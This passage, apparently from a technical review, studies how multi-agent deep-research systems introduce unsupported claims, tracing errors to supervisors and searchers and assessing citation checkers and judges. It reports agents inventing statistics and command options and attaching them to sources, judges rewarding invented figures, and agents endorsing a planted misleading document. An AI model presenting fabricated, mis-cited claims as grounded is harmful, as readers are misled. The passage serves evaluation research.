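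In Open Deep Research, the two main faults, drift and unsupported synthesis, tended to occur together. Of the 51 runs that drifted, 20 also had unsupported synthesis, compared with 5 of the 49 that didn't drift. An agent that has lost track of the request may collect the wrong evidence and then have to fill the gaps when it writes. Difficult tasks could also cause both faults, and the judge may have been more likely to find a second fault once it had found one.

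Yu and colleagues attribute the drift to text accumulating in the context window, which makes the original instructions less prominent. In LangChain's system, an instruction could also get lost before the research begins, when a model condenses the request into a brief.

A study from the phone maker Oppo, which The Decoder covered, found instead that research systems fail because they have trouble combining evidence and handling uncertainty, not because the request confuses them. The DeepHalluBench results suggest that both conclusions can be true. Fewer than 4 per cent of the agents' planned actions strayed from the request, but the systems left 4 to 28 per cent of its conditions unaddressed. An agent can understand the question and take sensible steps towards answering it, yet never search for something the user specified.

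## Which agent introduces the errors that reach the final report?

A trace can also help show which agent introduced an unsupported claim. In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues used traces from AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit to check each agent's work against the material it had received. They then attributed unsupported sentences in the final reports to individual agents. In all three systems, they attributed most of these sentences to the supervisor, although in AI-Q and MS-Agent it made far fewer errors per sentence than the searchers did.

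### Testing one agent against its own inputs

A page summariser receives web pages, a searcher receives search results, and a supervisor receives notes or drafts. The test treats this material as correct, so an agent isn't blamed for mistakes already in it. But an agent is supposed to leave out anything that arrived without a citation.

The judge, GPT-5 mini, first looks in the inputs for every passage that supports the sentence and must copy each one word for word. A program checks that the passages appear in the inputs, and another call to the model checks that together they support the whole sentence. If either check fails, the judge gets feedback and tries again, up to five times.

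If the model finds no passages, or the passages support only part of the sentence, it labels the sentence a hallucination. For example, AI-Q's supervisor cited a Japanese study of how much consumers would pay for food hygiene and for protection against deliberate contamination, but the notes it had received did not support two parts of its sentence. Some of these points do appear on the cited page, so the supervisor may already have had this information, and a hallucination in this sense is not always a fabrication.

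If the sentence passes, the model identifies the citations for each supporting passage, and the program discards passages without any. If the remaining passages no longer support the sentence, the verdict is reliance on uncited input. In a report on machine learning for investors, AI-Q's supervisor wrote that users can see which inputs a model attends to. The supervisor took this claim from a searcher's uncited text and cited a journal article for it.

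Finally, the program checks the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the verdict is "uncited output." AI-Q's sentence about Berkshire Hathaway received this verdict because it had lost its link to the company's 1992 letter.

If the sentence does have citations, let *C*(*s*) be the set of sources cited for the sentence and *C*(*p*) the set cited for a supporting passage *p*. The program keeps only the passages for which

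*C*(*p*) ⊆ *C*(*s*)

or, in words, those whose sources all appear among the sentence's own. If these passages don't support the sentence, the verdict is insufficient citations. The searcher's sentence about PwC's investment in AI failed here, because its percentage came from documents that it didn't cite.

The citation rule is strict. If a searcher's note cites two pages for the number of bus routes in Port Ellery and the writer keeps only one of the links, the program discards the passage and finds the citations insufficient, even if the remaining page gives the number. The program doesn't open the cited pages at this stage, so it can't distinguish harmless omissions from harmful ones.

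The check for support is more lenient. Its instructions count a sentence as fully supported if "most information" in it is supported, so a sentence with one wrong detail might pass.

Each sentence also gets only one verdict, from the first check it fails, so a made-up claim without a citation counts as a hallucination and not as a citation error.

For text copied directly from a page, the only check needed is whether the full page supports the extract. An extract can fail this check if it leaves out context that changes its meaning.

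### Following a faulty sentence back

To find where the errors in a finished report came from, the program first picks out the sentences that need a citation but have no cited source supporting them. It checks these sentences against the pages saved in the trace.

For each of these sentences, the program first tests the agent that produced the final text. If it finds a fault, it attributes an error to that agent and stops. Otherwise, it repeats the procedure on the agents that wrote the supporting passages identified by the test. A sentence may draw on several passages, so the program can trace one sentence to several errors. If it reaches a web page without finding a fault, it attributes no error to any agent.

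When the program traced the claim about the US Space Force's tracking data, it passed AI-Q's supervisor and searcher because both had repeated their input faithfully and kept its citations. It then checked Tavily's answer, found no support for it in the retrieved pages, and attributed the error to a hallucination by the page summariser.

In another example, a searcher invented a procedure for making a Google cloud service add and remove machines on a schedule, including command options that don't appear in the official documentation it cited. AI-Q's supervisor reduced this to vague advice that schedules should "reflect business windows", and kept the link. The vague version is harder for a reader to recognise as false. Checking the supervisor's text only against the searcher's note would also miss the error, because the note supports the advice.

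A searcher also wrote that large public pension investors hold 6 to 7 per cent of their assets in infrastructure. It cited an OECD report, but the figures came from other documents it had read. The supervisor repeated the figures with the same citation. The program again passed the supervisor and attributed the error to the searcher, this time for insufficient citations.

### How often each agent makes mistakes

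Hirsch and colleagues also sampled sentences from every type of agent, whether or not the report used them. They took up to ten per agent type for each of 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, and discarded sentences that didn't need a citation. The table shows the share of the remaining sentences that had a mistake.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
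| Separate writer | – | 61.6% | – |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Searcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Page summariser, several pages at once | 62.0% | – | – |
| Page summariser, one page at a time | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Extracts copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |

Agents made few mistakes when they worked with one page at a time, but mistakes became common once they had to combine several sources. Low error rates are unsurprising for extracts, since copied text can go wrong only by losing its context. But MS-Agent's page summaries were also almost free of errors, even though GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in that system, writes them.

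Hallucinations made up 79 per cent of the mistakes by AI-Q's searchers, or about 56 per cent of their sampled sentences. The other mistakes were citation faults. Sentences with only partial support also counted as hallucinations, so the searchers' 70.8 per cent error rate isn't the share of their sentences that were false. For AI-Q's supervisor, hallucinations made up 31 per cent of mistakes, or about 10 per cent of sentences.

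The program also tested AI-Q's searchers more strictly than the other systems' searchers. In AI-Q, it looked for each sentence's own citations in the searchers' notes. In MS-Agent, it matched each sentence with all the sources listed for the note, and in TrajectoryKit, with every page the searcher had found. These looser rules make citation faults less likely, but a gap remains if we count only hallucinations, which affected about 43 per cent of the sampled sentences from MS-Agent's searchers.

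### Why the supervisor gets most of the blame

The table shows how many of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them, and which agents the program attributed the failures to.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors blamed on the supervisor | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Errors blamed on the separate writer | – | 47.4% | – |
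| Errors blamed on searchers | 14.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Errors blamed on the page summariser | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Hallucinations as a share of all errors | 31% | 11% | 95% |

For AI-Q, the program attributed 200 errors to the supervisor and 35 to the searchers. The percentages imply a total of about 236, which leaves one error for the page summariser, probably the Space Force claim. Nearly half of the supervisor's errors were uncited output, like the Berkshire sentence.

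AI-Q's supervisor can have an error rate of only 30.9 per cent and still cause 84.7 per cent of the errors, because these are percentages of different totals. The supervisor writes the report, so its sampled sentences are sentences in the report. Of every 100 that need a citation, about 41 have no citation that supports them, and the supervisor makes a mistake in about 31. If those 31 are all among the 41, the supervisor is at fault in three-quarters of the failures. That is not far from 84.7 per cent, given that the sample is small and one sentence can produce several errors. For TrajectoryKit, the same calculation gives 92.5 out of 92.9, or nearly all the failures.

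The calculation doesn't work for MS-Agent. Its supervisor made a mistake in about 17 of every 100 sampled sentences, while about 72 of every 100 sentences in the report lacked support. The supervisor could account for less than a quarter of the failures, but the tracing attributed more than half to it. This may be partly because MS-Agent cites internal notes. The program ignores these citations in a finished report but accepts them in the work of earlier agents, so the sample and the tracing may have treated them differently.

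The order in which the program checks the agents also makes it more likely to attribute errors to the supervisor. It starts with the last agent and stops at the first fault it finds, so a later fault can hide an earlier one. Suppose a searcher wrongly writes that waits fell across all of Port Ellery and cites the transport office's review. The supervisor copies the sentence but drops the link. The program finds uncited output, attributes the error to the supervisor and stops. If the supervisor had kept the link, the program would have gone on to check the searcher and found the misreading.

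The program is therefore less likely to attribute errors to an agent further from the final report. It attributed none to MS-Agent's searchers, although they made mistakes in 46.6 per cent of their sampled sentences, because it tests a searcher only if the supervisor and the writer both pass. In TrajectoryKit, the supervisor failed so often that the program seldom went any further. The supervisor's 100 per cent share of the errors is good evidence that it is unreliable, but doesn't show that the searchers are reliable.

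The results for MS-Agent's writer also suggest that some errors stay hidden. In the sample, 78 per cent of its mistakes were hallucinations. In the finished reports, hallucinations made up 11 per cent of all errors and about 1 per cent of the supervisor's, which implies that they made up about 22 per cent of the writer's. The supervisor may have removed many of the writer's hallucinations, but some may also have been counted as the supervisor's errors. If the writer invents a claim without a citation and the supervisor leaves it in, the error is attributed to the supervisor for relying on uncited input.

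AI-Q's design can put its supervisor in a similar position. The planner passes on facts from the web without citations. The developers intended this, so it doesn't count as an error. If the supervisor uses one of those facts, the program attributes the error to the supervisor.

Other researchers use the opposite rule and blame the earliest error that mattered. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this as the first step in a failed run where a correction would have prevented the failure, had the run continued from the corrected step.

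This rule would assign the error in the Port Ellery example to neither agent, because correcting only one of them wouldn't be enough. Correcting the searcher's note would make the report's sentence accurate but leave it without a link. Correcting the supervisor would restore the link, but to a page that doesn't support the sentence. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier work, which assumed a single decisive error although small errors may add up.

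*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) describes three ways for a language model to search a log for a decisive error: reading the whole log at once, judging one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that contains the mistake. According to *AgenTracer*, even strong reasoning models generally identified the responsible agent or step less than 10 per cent of the time. The claim-tracking method that Wang and colleagues tested raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from about 22 to 55 out of 100 on a score that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, according to NJU-LINK's *Span-level error localization for deep-research agents* (2026). The method used by Hirsch and colleagues makes each step easier by comparing one sentence with the inputs of one agent.

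Blaming the last fault is useful to a developer, because better research can't fix a sentence if the supervisor then drops its citation. But the shares don't predict how many errors a perfect supervisor would remove, since some sentences, like the one in the port example, would still be wrong. When Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's supervisor not to use uncited information, one of two repairs they tried, the searchers' share of the errors rose from 14.8 to 23.0 per cent. A share can rise because another agent makes fewer errors, but some of the increase may have come from searchers' mistakes in sentences previously blamed on the supervisor.

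### Strong models or good design?

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, hallucinations made up a smaller share of the mistakes by agents closer to the final report. In AI-Q, the share was 79 per cent for the searchers and 31 per cent for the supervisor. In MS-Agent, it was 92 per cent for the searchers, 78 per cent for the writer and zero for the supervisor.

Both systems give their supervisors much stronger models than their searchers. Hirsch and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for these results, so the results don't show that text becomes more reliable as it moves through a system. TrajectoryKit fits this explanation. All of its agents run on the small model gpt-oss-20b, and hallucinations made up most of the mistakes at every stage. Its supervisor repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

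They conclude that the main type of error depends more on the model's strength than on the architecture, which the three systems largely share. But TrajectoryKit's supervisor has to match claims with sources itself, so it could attach facts to the wrong pages whatever model it runs on.

The error rate also depends heavily on the task. With the same model in every role, TrajectoryKit's error rate was 14.9 per cent for summarising a page, 50.0 per cent for answering a sub-question and 92.5 per cent for writing the report. In MS-Agent, GPT-5 nano summarised pages with almost no errors, while the larger GPT-5 mini made errors in about half of its sentences as a searcher and more than half as a writer.

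Model strength still matters when the task is similar. TrajectoryKit's summaries of single pages had about 16 times the error rate of MS-Agent's. But TrajectoryKit cut long pages at 200,000 characters and MS-Agent at 50,000, so the model may not explain the whole difference.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by running each system with the same model in every role, then repeating the test with a stronger model. *VeriTrace* (2026) did part of this by rerunning three published systems, including WebWeaver, on one Qwen model and comparing the quality of their reports, but nobody seems to have also traced the errors to particular agents in such a comparison. In a smaller experiment, researchers could run AI-Q's searchers on GPT-5.2, the model its supervisor uses, to see how much of the searchers' 70.8 per cent error rate comes from their weaker model.

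### How reliable are these figures?

All these results come from 20 English tasks. Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q on all 50 English tasks in the benchmark and found a citation recall of 64.5 per cent, with a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. If results vary as much across the 20 tasks, the standard error for the smaller sample is about 6 points, and AI-Q's true recall could plausibly be between about 46 and 71 per cent. The gaps between the three systems are too large to be explained by this uncertainty, but small differences between agents may not be. The figures also leave out tables, which often contain many of a research report's numbers.

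To check the program's labels, Hirsch and colleagues had graduate students classify 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two students judged each sentence, and a third decided when they disagreed. The students could choose any of the four faults, no fault, or no need for a citation. The program's label matched theirs for 76 per cent of the sentences.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because two judges who often choose the same common label will sometimes match without looking at the evidence. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance, then

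κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The program's labels matched the human labels for 76 per cent of sentences, with a kappa of 0.62, which implies that about 37 per cent would match by chance. The first two students had a kappa of 0.71 with each other, so the program agreed with people only a little less than the students agreed with each other. Some of the mismatches in the other 24 per cent may not change which agent is blamed, because different types of citation error are attributed to the same agent.

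The students' instructions describe the inputs as a plan, searchers' notes and a list of verified addresses, which is what AI-Q's supervisor receives. The check therefore seems to cover only the supervisor's sentences, so it gives less reason to trust the 70.8 per cent for AI-Q's searchers or any of the figures for MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

The tracing also depends on finding the right supporting passages, since these determine which agent the program examines next. The program and the students chose the same passages for 75 per cent of the relevant sentences. A wrong choice early in the tracing could lead the program to the wrong searcher, although sometimes two passages contain the same fact and either would do.

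### High scores for reports with little support

TrajectoryKit's citation recall was 7.1 per cent, so only about one in 14 of the sentences that needed a citation in its reports had one that supported it. MS-Agent's recall was four times as high, yet Hirsch and colleagues describe TrajectoryKit's score on RACE, the DeepResearch Bench measure of report quality, as competitive with MS-Agent's.

This is possible because the RACE judge doesn't have access to the citations. An invented statistic could even raise the score, since a report with precise figures may look more thorough or insightful than one with a note that none were found.

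Developers can therefore raise a system's ranking without making its reports easier to verify. The ranking is also a poor guide to the reports in this study. In spring 2026, Du and colleagues listed two versions of MS-Agent, with scores of 54.97 and 55.31. Both used Qwen3.5-Plus with GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, but the version with 28.5 per cent recall used three sizes of GPT-5. After the benchmark changed its judge, a leaderboard snapshot from 14 September 2026 in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* included none of the three systems.

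Other measures of quality also don't directly check whether the sources support the text. DeepConsult, for example, has a language model choose between two reports. According to *FS-Researcher* (2026), the model judges them on instruction following, comprehensiveness, completeness and writing quality.

*DeepResearchEval* (2026) found a similar gap between quality and factual accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5's research agent had the second-highest quality score of nine systems, but 61 per cent of the statements checked in its reports were correct, compared with 76 per cent for OpenAI's agent. Of the 57 statements per report from Claude's agent, only about 6 were clearly wrong, while about 16 counted as neither right nor wrong.

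Lower citation recall does not necessarily mean that a system invented more. MS-Agent had much lower recall than AI-Q, but hallucinations made up a smaller share of its errors. Applying those shares to the unsupported sentences suggests that about 13 of every 100 sentences needing a citation contained a hallucination in AI-Q, compared with 8 in MS-Agent and 88 in TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent's figure is probably too low, because its supervisor's citation errors can hide the writer's inventions. But many of its failures were missing or unusable links, which a program might be able to repair from the stored notes. This would not work for TrajectoryKit's invented statistics, which have no correct link.

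## Can the checkers be trusted, and is a supported claim a true one?

A citation check compares a sentence with a page, so a false sentence passes if the page contains the same mistake. The page may also be out of date. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an abstract that supports the claim that ADHD medication doesn't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Later studies with longer follow-up reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A report that cited the abstract would be grounded, but its readers would miss the newer evidence.

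### False claims with good citations

*DREAM* isolates this problem in a small experiment. The researchers wrote true and false versions of 15 claims and matched each version with a page that supports it. For example, one true claim was that illegal activity makes up less than 1 per cent of cryptocurrency transactions, and its false version was that about 46 per cent of bitcoin transactions are illegal, with a 2019 study cited. As the researchers replaced more of the true claims with false ones, the score from FACT, the citation check from DeepResearch Bench, stayed at about 100 per cent. The score from a checker that searched the web for independent evidence fell at nearly the same rate as the share of true claims.

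The researchers chose pages that would pass a citation check, so FACT was almost certain to pass them. Some of the false claims are also hedged, such as the claim that widespread use of electric cars "may increase emissions". To reject a claim like that, a checker has to weigh the evidence as a whole, which is harder than spotting a myth.

In real reports, too, better support didn't always come with better accuracy. Of the three open systems that *DREAM* compares, LangChain's had the highest score for citations, 16 out of 100, but the lowest for factual accuracy, 45. Smolagents, which rarely cites anything, scored 5 for citations and 58 for accuracy. The two systems ran on different models, so this doesn't show that citing makes a report less accurate.

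Research agents can also adopt a falsehood from a single page. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added one misleading document to the material that agents could retrieve. The share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion rose from zero to 54.7 per cent on average. The researchers designed the documents to look credible, so this isn't the rate to expect on the open web. But they kept only documents that five models had all identified as misleading, and three of those models also ran the open-source agents in the test. A model may therefore identify a document as misleading when asked to check it, yet rely on it during research.

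*CompareDR* (2026) addresses the gap between support and truth by having its judge give two verdicts on each claim. For one, the judge considers only the pages that the report cited for the claim. For the other, it may also use additional sources. The instructions forbid the judge to pass a failed citation because those additional sources support the claim.

### How good are the cited sources?

In the post that Willison quotes, Anthropic's engineers say that early versions of their agents consistently chose content farms over better sources that ranked lower in search results, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Content farms are sites that mass-produce pages to rank highly in those results. Human testers noticed the problem, and adding rules of thumb about source quality to the prompts helped fix it. The passage gives no figures.

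In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of sources cited by ordinary models with web search, not by research agents. They put 11,200 Stack Exchange questions to ten models and examined 761,495 citations. A judge model sorted each source by type, and a table checked by specialists listed how suitable each type was for the subject. For example, a personal blog might be suitable for a cooking question but not for a medical one.

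By this measure, 27.1 per cent of citations came from unsuitable source types, and 30.6 per cent misrepresented the source. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable source only 8.0 per cent of the time but misrepresented 42.3 per cent of its sources. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1 and 12.3 per cent. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between choosing good sources and reporting them faithfully. The evidence is weaker than the number of citations suggests, because the models came from only five companies and models from the same company scored similarly.

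The table also rates the type of site, not the individual page. A specialist's blog would get a lower rating as a source on a medical question, although Anthropic's engineers counted personal blogs among the better sources their agents had missed. The 27.1 per cent is therefore a rough measure of risk, and some of those pages may be good sources.

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rated 3,996 sources on eight measures, including accuracy, authority and freshness. GPT-5 again came first among the systems compared. The researchers calibrated their automatic evaluator on only 45 human-graded pages, and one of the researchers works for Gensee, whose search tool came third. In a separate experiment, a simpler DeepSeek model with a good search tool outperformed a reasoning model with a worse one. Seo, Jeong and colleagues likewise found that differences between companies explained 96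 per cent of the variation in source suitability. A developer who wants better sources may gain more from changing the search tool than the model.

A page that looks suitable can still be hard to verify. According to *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026), 60.8 per cent of the health pages cited by ChatGPT listed no references. A detection tool classified about half of the pages and labelled 22.6 per cent of those AI-written. Such tools make mistakes, but some citations probably lead to AI-generated text.

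A report can also cite good sources but choose them one-sidedly. HERO, for example, argued for or against the death penalty depending on how the question was worded. Venkit therefore scores one-sidedness separately from citation accuracy, and treats it as a serious problem when it affects at least 40 per cent of a system's answers.

### Specialists check reports in their own fields

To test how well people can judge whether a report's claims are true, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had each published a first-author paper in their field, such as control theory, environmental engineering or public health. Each student wrote six research questions, had AI systems answer them, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The main test set contains 15 reports, which implies only five students.

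The specialists checked about 40 claims per report, which the researchers had selected for importance and risk of error. In this study, a claim counts as supported if evidence backs every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts it. The evidence can come from anywhere in the literature, so the standard is closer to a test of truth than a test of grounding.

The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the 621 in the test set. They made 120 of these by planting an error in a genuine sentence from a report. In one, they swapped the findings of two papers. In another, they changed a rate of about one antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. In a third, they called perseverance the primary factor associated with language learners' listening scores, when the study had found it was one of several. Errors like these take little work to produce,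 because the researchers only have to confirm that their change made the sentence wrong.

The other 23 hidden claims were true. For these, the researchers chose narrow claims with a citation, such as a single statistic. A language model compared each one with its source, and a person then reviewed it.

The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them, but they still got only 87 of the 143 right (60.8 per cent). The tests' answers seem sound, because the specialists later agreed with 99.3 per cent of them after seeing how the researchers had made the claims.

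### Audit-then-Score

If specialists make this many mistakes, a test that treats their labels as final will mark some of a model's correct answers wrong. Huang and colleagues propose Audit-then-Score, in which the model checks every claim and, where it disagrees with the current label, submits a new one with evidence. An auditor compares that evidence with the reasons for the current label and accepts the new label if the case for it is stronger. The researchers score the model only after these revisions.

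The specialists first labelled the claims on their own and then audited three increasingly capable agents. They didn't know how good each agent was, and they were warned that both the agents and their own earlier labels could be wrong.

| Round | Agent that disputed the labels | Claims that needed the specialists' attention | Hidden claims labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 60.8% |
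| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 90.9% |

The three audits together took about a third of the specialists' total time. But an audit can't correct a mistake that the agent shares with the current label, because the two agree and no dispute arises. Of the 28 hidden claims that were still labeled wrongly after the first audit, the agent had made the same mistake on 16.

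### Better evidence, deference or suspicion?

The specialists may have improved because the agents brought them better evidence, or because they deferred to the agents. The first audit's results help distinguish these explanations. Huang and colleagues report those results as percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of hidden claims.

| Specialist's first label | Agent's label | Claims | Specialist right after the audit |
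|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists switched in 32 of the 40 cases where the agent was right and they were wrong, but in only 4 of the 23 where the agent was wrong and they were right. If they had always deferred to the agent, they would have got 104 claims right instead of 115, so deference alone doesn't explain the improvement.

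Suspicion might explain much of the specialists' accuracy in the disputes. Most of the hidden claims were false, so a specialist could have done well by calling every disputed claim "unsupported". If the disputed claims had the same mix of true and false as the whole set, this rule would have been right in about 53 of the 63 disputes, and the specialists were right in 51. They may well have weighed the evidence carefully, but we can't tell from these totals. Separate results for true and false claims would help settle this.

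The mix of true and false claims also makes the specialists' 60.8 per cent accuracy hard to interpret. The researchers describe a ratio of one true claim to four false ones, but in the final test set it was closer to one to five. Answering "unsupported" every time would have scored 84 per cent. The specialists caught at most 87 of the 120 planted errors, and only 64 if they recognised all the true claims.

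Ordinary claims have a very different mix of true and false. Of the claims that the researchers hadn't altered, 27 per cent had a final label of "unsupported". If natural errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, a specialist who recognised every true claim and caught 64 out of every 120 errors would be right about 87 per cent of the time on that mix. The results therefore don't show that specialists misjudge 40 per cent of the claims in an ordinary report. The finding that they miss many errors is much firmer.

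The final score of 90.9 per cent is better evidence for the procedure, because rejecting every claim couldn't produce it. But it is only ten more correct answers than rejecting everything would give, and a specialist could reach it by rejecting every false claim and recognising just 10 of the 23 true ones. There was also no comparison group that rechecked the claims without an agent's help, so some of the improvement may have come from rechecking alone.

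### DeepFact-Eval and earlier fact-checkers

DeepFact-Eval, the agent in the last two rounds, reads the whole report to understand a claim in context. It then writes several search queries and has a model summarise the documents it finds. Because a summary may leave out an important detail, it also asks follow-up questions about each document. If there still isn't enough evidence, it searches once more before giving a verdict with reasons.

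The table compares it with two alternatives. SAFE, an earlier fact-checker, splits a sentence into separate facts and judges each one from the snippets in Google's search results. Huang and colleagues also adapted GPT Researcher, the open-source research agent from the archive tests, to check claims.

| Checker | Verdicts correct | Share of supported claims it accepted | Share of accepted claims that were supported |
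|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT Researcher, GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 87.9% |

DeepFact-Eval beats SAFE by 27.5 percentage points with the same model, but SAFE is a weak baseline. About 60 per cent of the claims in the test set were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have beaten SAFE too. SAFE tends to reject a claim when no snippet contains the evidence, and claims in research reports often depend on details deep inside a document. GPT Researcher makes the opposite mistake and accepts almost any claim on the right subject.

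The test also somewhat favours DeepFact-Eval, because the labels include changes it proposed in the second and third rounds. A fairer comparison would use only the hidden claims, whose answers no agent could change. Huang and colleagues say no other checker beat DeepFact-Eval on those, but they don't give the margin.

Checking a claim this way costs about $1.16 with GPT-4.1, so checking a report with 300 claims would cost nearly $350. Checking ten related claims together reduces the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowers accuracy to 76.3 per cent.

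### Replacing the human auditor

Huang and colleagues also had the three agents audit one another. Each agent checked the hidden claims alone, then compared its verdicts with another agent's and settled the differences. In every pairing, the labels settled in the audit were more accurate than the audited agent's original labels. A weak agent auditing a strong one did about as well as a strong agent auditing a weak one, which suggests that the available evidence mattered more than the auditor's skill.

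This is encouraging, but it covers only one round of auditing. All three agents ran on OpenAI models, and two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so they probably miss some of the same errors. If agents kept auditing one another, the labels could gradually come to reflect what these models tend to accept. The researchers recognise this risk and plan to update the benchmark mainly with agents, but to bring specialists back whenever more than 5 per cent of the labels change.

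### Biased judges and ambiguous labels

LLM judges have known biases. They tend to prefer longer answers, can change their preference when two answers swap places, and may favour writing by models from their own family. The length and order biases matter most when a judge compares whole reports, as in RACE. When a judge checks one sentence against one source page, the main risk is that it is too strict or too lenient.

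*DREAM* offers a small test of whether a judge model favors reports written by a model from its own family. Smolagents wrote its reports with Claude Opus 4.6, and two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, scored them. The Claude judge gave Smolagents 57.6 for factual accuracy, about three points more than DeepSeek did, while the two judges' scores for the other systems differed by little more than one point. But the Claude judge ranked Smolagents last of the three systems for writing quality, and DeepSeek ranked it first. This is weak evidence either way, since only one of the systems used a Claude model.

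The choice of judge can change a score by much more than a few points. Smolagents scored 9 for the authority of its sources when Claude was the judge and 61 when DeepSeek was. Both judges still ranked the three systems in the same order on this measure.

Researchers usually validate a judge against human labels, which can also be wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had four models check 1,749 pairs of statements and documents from 14 existing test collections. People then re-examined 344 pairs where a model disagreed with the label and gave apparently sound reasons. They found that 6.7 per cent of all the labels were wrong and another 9.1 per cent were ambiguous.

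Some of the ambiguity came from missing background knowledge. In one case, the answer depended on whether "United" and "Red Devils" meant the same football club. Rounding also caused ambiguity. If the Port Ellery review gave a fall of 19.6 per cent, one careful person might accept "a fifth" and another might not.

After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous pairs, MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, dropped from second to fifth place among nine checkers. Two of the best judges, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85.3 per cent of the clear cases but only 69.2 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Both models are now old, but newer ones will probably still disagree about sentences with no single correct label.

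People rechecked only the labels where at least one of the four models had given a different answer, so they missed any mistakes that all four models shared with the original annotators. The true share of wrong labels in the sample could therefore be higher.

### If the judge is wrong one time in five

A reasonable assumption is that the judges in these studies get one verdict in five wrong. DeepFact-Eval did slightly better than that with GPT-4.1, and the program Hirsch and colleagues used did slightly worse, matching human labels for 76 per cent of sentences. Each wrong verdict changes the count of supported claims by one, so at this error rate the measured share can differ from the true share by at most 20 percentage points. The table applies this limit to some of the earlier results.

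| Result | Measured support | Possible true support |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 39–79% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 9–49% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 0–27% |
| GPT-5.4, up to 2 tool calls | 78.6% | 59–99% |
| GPT-5.4, up to 150 tool calls | 16.7% | 0–37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, up to 2 tool calls | 80.0% | 60–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, up to 150 tool calls | 57.9% | 38–78% |

AI-Q is better grounded than TrajectoryKit even in the worst case, but at least a fifth of AI-Q's sentences that need a citation lack support. Onweller and colleagues reported that GPT-5.4 declined with more tool calls, and that decline is too large for the judge's errors to explain, although the samples may have been small. Those errors could explain the decline for Opus 4.6. They don't affect the finding that nearly all links work, which doesn't depend on an LLM judge.

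These ranges allow the judge to be too strict with one system and too lenient with another. If it makes the same kinds of error at the same rates for both, the comparison is much safer. Suppose it accepts 80 per cent of supported claims and 20 per cent of unsupported ones. With a true support rate of *s*, the measured rate is

*m* = 0.8*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.2 + 0.6*s*

A true gap of 10 points would then appear as a gap of 6, so the judge would rank the systems correctly but understate the difference. Equal error rates are plausible for two versions of the same system, but less so for systems with very different writing styles, because long sentences with several claims are harder to judge.

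Low rates, such as DeepHalluBench's fabrication figures, are especially vulnerable to the judge's errors, which alone could account for differences of a few points between systems.

Tracing an error through several agents is harder still, because the judge has to be right at each step. If its mistakes are independent, the judge has a 64 per cent chance of getting two verdicts in a row right, and a 51 per cent chance of getting three. Hirsch and colleagues' findings about which errors came from AI-Q's supervisor are therefore more reliable than those about the searchers and the page summariser.

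## Which changes make reports better grounded?

Hirsch and colleagues traced errors in AI-Q and found that the supervisor, which writes the reports, was losing or misplacing citations, and that the searchers' notes were the least reliable text it received. These findings suggested two simple repairs, both applied to the supervisor. Other remedies are applied when citations are added, during research, just before delivery, or during training.

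### What the writer sees

Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes in the supervisor's input with extracts from the pages the notes cited, because extracts copied from single pages had rarely contained mistakes. In a separate test, they kept the notes and added the line "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" to the supervisor's prompt. They ran each version on the 50 English tasks in DeepResearch Bench. The figures after ± are standard errors.

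| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality (RACE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction about uncited information | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

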